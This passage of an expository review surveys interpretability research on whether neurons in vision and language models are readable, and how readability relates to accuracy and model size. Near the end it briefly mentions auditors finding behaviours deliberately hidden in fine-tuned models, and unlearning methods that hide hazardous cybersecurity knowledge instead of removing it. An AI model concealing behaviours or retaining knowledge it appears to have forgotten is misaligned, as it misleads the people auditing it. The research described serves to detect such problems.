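Nine networks are too few to detect a moderate correlation, and testing people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the task in 2024. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of nine examples. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The similarities come from DreamSim, a measure built from several vision networks and tuned to match human judgements of which pictures look alike. The estimated probability of a correct answer, with its terms rearranged, is

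$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big([s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)] + [s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)]\big)\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 0.5. The first bracket measures how much better the strongly activating photograph fits the strongly activating examples, and the second measures how much better the weakly activating photograph fits the weakly activating ones. A neuron's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs of photographs.

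The only adjustable number is $\alpha$, which sets how quickly $p$ moves away from 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to 5% of the human data and report a value of 0.16. The value is presumably a divisor, because multiplying by it would keep $p$ below about 0.66, and most reported scores are far higher.

In an invented example, a neuron responds to cars. A new picture of a car has a similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones. The weakly activating test picture has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4 to the same two sets. The brackets are then 0.2 and 0.1, and $p = \sigma(0.3/0.16) = 0.87$. If the neuron also responds to cats, and half of the strongly activating examples are cats, the car's average similarity to the strongly activating set might drop to 0.4. The probability then falls to 0.78. So a polysemantic neuron gets a lower score, but the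 score can still be far above chance.

For individual neurons, the automated score correlated at 0.80 with the human scores from 2023. Noise in the human answers limits any measure's correlation with them to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the neurons predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen neurons in between.

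When scores were averaged over each network, their correlation with human scores was 0.98. This test is weaker than it looks because it covers only 14 conditions, some of which are the same two networks tested in several settings. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task. LPIPS, an older similarity measure, also reached 0.98 across networks, but its correlation for individual neurons was only about 0.5.

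### More accurate networks had lower scores

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score for more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet (Inception v1) had the highest average, even though it contains the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The paper's text gives the correlation as −0.5 (Pearson) and −0.55 (Spearman, based on rank order only), while its plot gives −0.54 and −0.59. By either Pearson figure, accuracy accounts for at most about 30% of the variation in scores. That leaves room for networks that are both accurate and readable, and this table lists some that no other network beat on both measures.

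| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 (small) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

EVA-02's accuracy is more than 16 percentage points higher than GoogLeNet's, and its score is 0.018 lower, about a sixth of the whole range of scores. A network can therefore be far more accurate than GoogLeNet and almost as readable by this measure, although most of the accurate networks are not.

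The averages differ mainly because some networks have a group of neurons that are very hard to read. The most readable neurons score about 0.95 in nearly every network. In the networks with the most varied scores, a second group sits just above 0.5, close to chance, while the rest score much like neurons in other networks. A low average usually means that more neurons are unreadable, rather than that every neuron is slightly harder to read. Colin and colleagues link this group to superposition, which is plausible, but a neuron would also score near chance if it responded to a single property that DreamSim does not capture.

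If superposition makes neurons hard to read, neurons in wider layers should be easier to read. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by their width relative to the rest of the network. The average score rose with width, with a correlation of 0.94 across the five groups. Across individual layers the correlation was only 0.26, so width is a poor predictor of any one layer's score. For batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, the correlation was 0.06. Scores also varied with depth, which may explain part of the effect of width, since later layers are often wider. Scores began high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth.

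Zimmermann and colleagues suggest another reason for the negative correlation. The score also fell during most of one network's training, and they suspect that training replaces simple detectors, such as those for colours, with more complex ones. If so, accurate networks would be harder to interpret because each feature is more complicated, even if no neuron represented more features.

### A shortcut in the forced-choice task

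Colin and colleagues found a problem with the task used in both studies. A participant can answer correctly by working out what a neuron does not respond to. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, the participant can correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what activates the neuron.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, so the shortcut helped more with ResNet-50.

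The automated score has the same weakness, because this shortcut increases its second bracket. In the car example, if the strongly activating examples carried no information, the first bracket would be zero but the second would still be 0.1, so the neuron would score $\sigma(0.1/0.16) = 0.65$ instead of 0.5. If the size of this increase varies with architecture, some of the differences among the 835 networks may come from the weakly activating examples.

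In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. This conclusion depends on subtracting the baseline. The networks are practically level if each is instead measured by how much of the distance between its baseline and a perfect score it covers, which is about 57% for both. Subtraction also assumes that people keep using the shortcut when informative examples are available. The new experiment gives a good reason to distrust small differences on the old task, but only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is more readable.

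### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that had no wrong option to rule out. Participants saw the photographs that most activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active in each one. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and one on the strongest spot scored 100. In the other task, they described the feature in words. The researchers used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure how well each description fitted the photographs, and a language model to measure how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

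Colin and colleagues studied six vision networks. Two had learned from class labels, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images, with or without captions, and can then be used for many tasks. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders found in each network's final representation, rather than single neurons. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to the network's classification. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

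| Network | Trained on | Pointing score | Fit of description | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

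Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained with labels. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and for agreement.

The size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The comparison may also favour the networks trained on labels, because the study selected features by their importance for ImageNet classes, and training a network to predict classes directly encourages features that match them. A foundation model may have readable features for things that ImageNet classes do not cover.

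### Whether there is a trade-off

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the readability scores and performance on three tasks: ImageNet classification, labelling every pixel of an image by category, and deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object. They conclude from this that readability is independent of capability and that the gap is not a trade-off between the two.

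| Task | Pointing score | Fit of description | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling pixels | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts into objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the estimate of −0.48 runs from −0.93 to +0.54, which includes a strong trade-off, no relationship and a moderate positive relationship.

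The estimates for classification are also close to the −0.5 to −0.59 found across 835 networks. Colin and colleagues used different tasks and units, and human judges, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but their results do not contradict the earlier correlation. All six estimates for classification and pixel labelling are negative, but they are not independent, because the three readability scores come from the same six networks and correlate with one another at 0.80 to 0.84.

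There is better evidence that readability can vary while accuracy stays about the same. DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP on ImageNet but score about 8 points lower on the pointing task. Accuracy therefore does not strictly determine readability, but the two could still tend to trade off.

Readability did correlate with locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that a concentrated activation gives people something definite to look at, such as a wheel, whereas a diffuse one leaves them guessing what a large region has in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on the pointing task and is one of the most capable of the six networks. Colin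 and colleagues take this as a sign that training for locality could reduce the gap.

Locality is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it has the same weakness as the evidence against a trade-off. Colin and colleagues tested about thirty correlations on six networks, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The pointing score and the measure of locality also come from the same heatmaps. In the 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised a neuron's activation was and how well people understood the neuron. That analysis compared neurons, while Colin and colleagues compared averages over whole networks, so both results could be right.

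Networks tended to have more readable features if they grouped broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. Agreement with people about fine visual detail had no clear relation to how readable the features were. Colin and colleagues speculate that foundation models' performance comes partly from effective features that people cannot easily understand. This resembles the final fall in Hubinger's curve, but six networks are far too few to test the idea.

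### Stronger networks that were easier to read

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found cases in which better networks were also more interpretable. They used another vision network to turn each of the image patches that most activate a neuron into a list of numbers that reflects the patch's content. A neuron's clarity is the average similarity between these lists. To measure polysemanticity, they split the patches into two clusters and subtracted the similarity between the clusters from 1. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would have dissimilar clusters and so high polysemanticity. In studies with more than 218 participants, the computed measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

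Among popular ImageNet networks, small and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less readable. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that superposition explains this in narrow networks such as ResNet-18. Vision transformers also scored poorly. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of ReLU in many transformers, because ReLU makes it easier to link a high activation to one specific pattern.

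Their comparison of two versions of ResNet-50 is especially useful because the architecture is the same. The version trained for longer was more accurate and had clearer neurons. For example, the less accurate version used one neuron for mop-like features to recognise both mops and the komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop, while the more accurate version had a neuron specific to the dog. Sharing a feature between the two classes lets the network use fewer features, but it makes the neuron harder to describe. This is only one pair of networks, and their training differed in more than length, so the comparison does not show which change made the neurons clearer.

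### What else differs between the networks

These results can all be right if accuracy and readability are related differently within a family of architectures than between families. For example, two convolutional networks might have accuracies of 70% and 76% and readability scores of 0.85 and 0.88, while two transformers have accuracies of 82% and 86% and scores of 0.80 and 0.83. In each family the more accurate network is more readable, but across all four networks the correlation is negative. A negative correlation pooled over 835 networks could therefore come from either this pattern or a real trade-off within each family.

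Newer architectures also tend to be trained with newer methods and on more data, so a difference between an old network and a new one may have little to do with accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues changed some training settings directly. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the neurons of VGG-13 clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on two ResNets. A penalty on activations improved every measure of readability they used.

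The studies also examine different layers. Zimmermann and colleagues left out only the first and last layers of the 835 networks, while Dreyer and colleagues looked at the second-to-last layer and Colin and colleagues at the final representation. This could change the result, because in the 2023 experiment later layers were more readable than earlier ones in the two networks trained on very large datasets. A study of only the late layers would therefore make these two networks look more readable than a study of the whole network would. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that training on very large datasets may help later layers at the expense of earlier ones.

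The choice between neurons and directions matters for a similar reason. If accurate networks spread their features over more neurons, their neuron scores will fall even if every feature stays as easy to understand. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this, but in the six transformers they captured only 71% to 90% of the variance in a layer's activations, and people never saw the rest.

The automated judges are themselves vision networks, and the choice of judge can affect a ranking. Of the four foundation models, CLIP had the best-fitting descriptions when CLIP was the judge. When Colin and colleagues used BLIP instead, CLIP fell below both versions of DINO. SigLIP came last with every judge, and the labelled networks still ranked highest.

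### Separated classes and the generalisation gap

A 2020 competition compared networks under more controlled conditions, although it did not measure readability. Entrants received sets of trained networks that differed in settings such as width, depth, batch size and dropout. They had to use only each network's weights and training data to predict its generalisation gap, the difference between its training and test accuracy. The networks in the public tasks had almost perfect training accuracy, so the gap nearly equalled the test error.

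The winning entry, which Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe, relied partly on how well a layer separates the classes. For classes $i$ and $j$, let $S_i$ and $S_j$ be the typical distances of their activations from the class averages, and $M_{ij}$ the distance between the two averages. The Davies–Bouldin index is based on the ratio

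$$\frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

which is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. Natekar and Sharma averaged this ratio over pairs of classes.

The competition scored each measure by how much information it provided about the gap beyond what could be learned from the training settings, and higher scores were better. In the first layer, the index scored 1.8 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 8.0 for networks trained on SVHN, a set of house numbers. In a later layer, which Natekar and Sharma chose for these two tasks, it scored 25.2 and 22.2, respectively. Sharpness, an established measure of how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, scored 1.8 and 15.9 on the same tasks.

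Their winning entry multiplied the index by a second measure, the error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The product scored between 9 and 44 on the four final tasks but zero on CIFAR-10. Separation between classes can therefore help predict generalisation, but how well depends heavily on the task and the layer.

Even a perfect predictor of this kind would not show that networks that generalise have readable neurons. The random rotation that removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors would have left the distances between its classes unchanged.

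## Neurons in language models of different sizes

Studies of neurons in language models usually compare models of different sizes or examine one model closely. They rarely measure generalisation, so model size has to serve as a proxy for it. As with the vision models, models of different sizes also differ in other ways, so a trend with size is indirect evidence. A study of a single model can't show a trend.

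In 2023, researchers could explain only a small fraction of neurons, and larger models seemed harder to explain. In 2026, several groups reported that most neurons in much larger models are readable. By then, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron had changed as well as the models.

### Automated explanations in 2023

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to interpret neurons in GPT-2 automatically. They showed GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activation on each token and asked it to describe the neuron briefly. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. Each description's score was roughly the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scored 1 and a useless one about 0.

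Most scores were low, and they fell as the models being explained got larger. Bills and colleagues suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

A low score can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, that it does one thing that is hard to put into a sentence, or that GPT-4 described or simulated it badly. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, so they partly measured the explainer's ability. The downward trend with size shows that this method worked less well on larger models, but it doesn't establish that their neurons are more polysemantic.

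### Searching for the neuron that carries a feature

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with more than 100 features that people can name, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation, and searched for the neurons that represent them. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. For each feature, they trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one. If a classifier using one neuron detects French almost as well as a classifier using a hundred, the feature is concentrated in that neuron.

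On average, features became more concentrated as the models grew, but not all features followed this trend. Some had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

What neurons responded to also depended on their layer. Many neurons in early layers responded to a large collection of unrelated phrases. Such neurons can still identify a phrase in combination. For example, if one neuron responds to "social security" and twenty other phrases, and a second responds to "social security" and twenty different ones, the two are active together only for "social security". The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from patterns in the weights that the first quarter of the layers uses superposition much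 more than the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues were careful about calling a neuron "dedicated" to a feature, because they concluded that their methods could not establish that any neuron was monosemantic. Suppose a neuron is active for every politician's name and also for a lot of other text. The classifier makes the same errors whether the other text is unrelated to politicians, which would make the neuron polysemantic, or is all about politics, in which case the neuron represents a single feature broader than the one the researchers chose.

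The trend with size that Gurnee and colleagues found and the seemingly opposite one that Bills and colleagues found can both be right. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neuron for a known feature, while Bills and colleagues tried to describe whatever neurons the model had. A larger model could have a better neuron for French and also many thousands more neurons that nobody can describe.

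### How a gated neuron works

Most recent language models use a kind of neuron that GPT-2 did not have. In a transformer, each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of that list, $x$. One is the gate, $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$, and the other is the input, $u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. The activation is

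$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\, u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

and the neuron adds $a\, w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is a fixed list of numbers called its output vector. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative.

| Gate | Input | Activation | What the neuron adds |
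|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 | A large multiple of its output vector |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 | The same amount in the opposite direction |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | Almost nothing |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | Almost nothing |

An open gate can pass a strong positive or negative signal, so a gated neuron can have two quite different roles. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

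Many different texts can make $g$ and $u$ large, so the passages that trigger a neuron may seem unrelated. The neuron's contribution is much more constrained, because it is always the same vector, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron is active when the model is about to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of what triggers it doesn't mention John.

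In this example, the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron in practice adds the reverse of its output vector. A researcher who read the vector without checking the activation's sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to turn output vectors into words. It estimates how a small change at one layer affects what the model represents later on, and averages this over many tokens to get one fixed translation per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some tokens contribute very noisy estimates to this average, and propose a version that mostly discards them.

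Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons that are each still interpretable.

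The 1% figure is based on what neurons output, whereas earlier studies judged polysemanticity by what triggers them. The John neuron has unrelated triggers but a single output, so it would count as polysemantic only by the earlier standard. It is also debatable whether "John" is one concept, since the tool and the apostle share only a name. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that models pack unrelated features into neurons wherever there is room. If a neuron served several unrelated features that each needed a different effect, its one output vector would have to mix those effects. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw such mixtures, although a J-lens reading could miss a weak second effect or one that doesn't correspond to words.

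Output reading also doesn't explain what opens a neuron's gate. A researcher needs to know this to predict whether the John neuron will be active on a new sentence.

### One main job per pole

Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

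The percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata, who followed neurons during training, sees a chain of sensible extensions and calls the pattern "recursive generalization". Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of topics it covers depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata acknowledges these choices and advises against treating the 90% as a precise score.

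The same argument applies to the best-known polysemantic neuron, an Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. If that is right, earlier researchers thought the two were unrelated because they missed the shared property. But an inventive observer can find a link between almost any two things, so a plausible link is weak evidence by itself. A better test is whether the proposed description predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs.

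The change from 1.7% to 90% does not establish a trend with model size, because GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B also differ in architecture and training. The 2023 figure came from testing how well a description predicted activations, and the 2026 figure from judging how many jobs a pole has. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons ($0.9^2$). Some of those neurons would still have one job on the positive side and an unrelated job on the negative side.

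### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test descriptions more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has separate blocks of neurons called experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into "modes". Two activations belong to the same mode if the neuron plays a similar role in the circuit, even if the texts look different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

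AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the hardest test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation of those activations would have repaired.

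The 95% is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "places in the western United States" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text quite well, even though it is too broad. The problem is worse for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 1,000 passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50, while the neuron would be active in only one.

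The simulation test is stronger evidence because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a reason to care mainly about these extremes. The descriptions are also most precise there. Zimmermann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in vision models, where people understood a neuron's most extreme responses much better than its ordinary ones. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

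### How few neurons a prediction needs

Nobody could follow a prediction that depended on every neuron, even if each neuron had a short, accurate description. Several of the 2026 studies therefore measured how many neurons a prediction depends on.

Arora and colleagues used sentences such as "The parents …", which should continue with "are" and not "is". They ranked the roughly 460,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their influence on the choice of verb, kept only the highest-ranked active, and set the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons active preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting those neurons to their averages instead removed almost all of it. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

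Earlier work often concluded that neurons were a poor basis for such circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of coordinates. Many studies compared sparse autoencoders with a layer's summed output. No nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of that sum, so, as in the rotation example, nothing encourages features to line up with its axes. Using the activations before the summing step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed most of the remaining gap.

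In a second task, the model had to identify the state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing them changed the answer. This result goes further than the one for verbs because it locates a step of reasoning that does not appear in the output. Both tasks are narrow, though, and a small circuit is only useful to a reader who can also interpret its neurons.

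To test how many neurons the model needs for ordinary text, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in each token's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The average loss rose by 2.9%, but a few tokens could have been affected much more than the others. If the original loss were 2.0 per token, the same average rise could come from an increase of 0.058 on every token, or from an increase of 5.8 on 1% of tokens and no change on the rest. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, presumably those in the last row of the table above, where the gate and the input are both negative. So at least some weak activations seem to be useful.

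### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues ran this test on only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the paper found how many neurons must be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

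| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Whether this makes larger models easier to interpret depends on what one is trying to interpret. It helps with single neurons. If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on the average token, then the average neuron matters on 21.5% of tokens, compared with 37.9% in the smallest model, so its role is probably narrower and easier to describe. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' observation that some features split into finer ones as models grow.

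But 21.5% is still a lot. A neuron that only recognised the Titanic would not matter on one token in five. Some neurons may be active almost all the time, or neurons may have many effects besides their main function. The test may also keep more neurons than necessary, since it ranks them by the strength of their activations and a strong activation may have little effect. The choice of ranking does affect the result. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert, a block that is active on every token and that the original test had left alone. The model then needed about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, which ranks neurons within each layer, and 12% when all of them were ranked together.

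For someone who wants to explain one prediction in full, the number of neurons needed matters more than their share of the total. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and needs an average of about 780 neurons per layer. The largest has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 per layer. Between these two models, the number needed grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.84, so doubling the total would increase the number to examine by about 79%.

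The number of unexplained neurons also grows with model size. If 3% of neurons are unexplained, which is about the middle of Cammarata's range for poles, the smallest Gemma model would rely on about 420 unexplained neurons for each token, and the largest on about 8,600. To keep the number at 420 in the largest model, the unexplained share would have to fall to about 0.15%. Larger models' individual predictions could therefore be harder to explain even if their neurons are cleaner on average.

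The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models. They start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase and a stricter limit. Their better predictions may also depend on the extra neurons. To compare readability at equal performance, one could remove neurons from the large model until it performed only as well as the small one, then count those left. If fewer than 14,000 were left, the large model would be easier to read at that level of performance.

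These counts are consistent with the circuits of 100 or 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, close in size to Llama 3.1 8B, needed 105,000 neurons per token to preserve its predictions for every possible next token on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues had to preserve only a choice between two verbs, and they set the other neurons to their averages instead of to zero. Many of the 105,000 neurons probably affect "is" and "are" equally, for example by establishing that the text is in English, so someone asking why a model chose one answer over another can ignore them.

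inneratom-ai measured only sparsity, so the title of the post goes further than its data. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token and every one of them could be perfectly readable. The post promises a separate study that will test the 90% figure by labelling neurons.

### Which texts the neurons see

A neuron can look selective because it receives only a narrow range of text. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router assigns tokens to experts. If the router sent one expert only recipes, a neuron there might be active only for "butter" and "flour", and an observer would mistake the router's sorting for the neuron's selectivity. inneratom-ai tested this in two such models by grouping the same tokens by similarity, using a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that the sorting accounts for much of their apparent selectivity.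 inneratom-ai has not yet run the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a broader objection. One reason to study the inside of a model is to anticipate what it will do in situations that nobody has tested. Descriptions of neurons that hold up on ordinary documents may not hold up there. The post proposes several harder kinds of text, including random nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

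This is the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution error, applied to explanations instead of networks. A description of the Titanic neuron might be right for every passage in an encyclopedia but wrong for a prompt full of gibberish, where the neuron could be active for some unrelated reason. The descriptions may still hold on such text, but Tigges and colleagues couldn't show this by comparing activating passages with random ones.

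### Naming neurons and understanding a model

According to *Media Monitor*, *MIT Technology Review* also collected reactions from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 2023 study with Gurnee, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

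These reactions came before the technical studies of November 2026, which partly address Potts's complaint, since the claim that neurons are readable now rests on measurements as well as one researcher's impressions. The measurements do much less to address Hilton's point. The percentage of a model's neuron poles that someone can name is different from the percentage of the model they understand, so they can name 90% of the poles and still understand very little of the model.

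Suppose a researcher knows that one neuron responds to medical questions, another responds to requests for a dose, and a third makes a refusal more likely. The researcher can't tell from these labels whether the first two together activate the third. That depends on the weights between them and on everything else that feeds the third neuron's gate, and it may also depend on combinations that have no label. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that some readers have taken the essay's claims too far.

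Using the labels is one way to judge their worth. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what triggers them and what they write, without any further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in fine-tuned models.

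Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped to show how they hid it. This finding about how a model behaves comes closer than a list of labels to what Hilton means by understanding, although it explains only one narrow behaviour.

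## The same network before and after it generalises

Researchers can remove most of the differences that complicate comparisons between models by following one network as it trains, or by training the same architecture on different data. Many things still change during training, but the number of neurons and which neurons are connected stay the same.

### Grokking

The best-known example of a network that generalises late comes from arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables, such as a table for division modulo 97. (In arithmetic modulo 97, every number is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 97.) Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run, they trained the network on half of the table, and it got almost all of that half right within 1,000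 steps. On the other half, it improved little for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get almost everything right.

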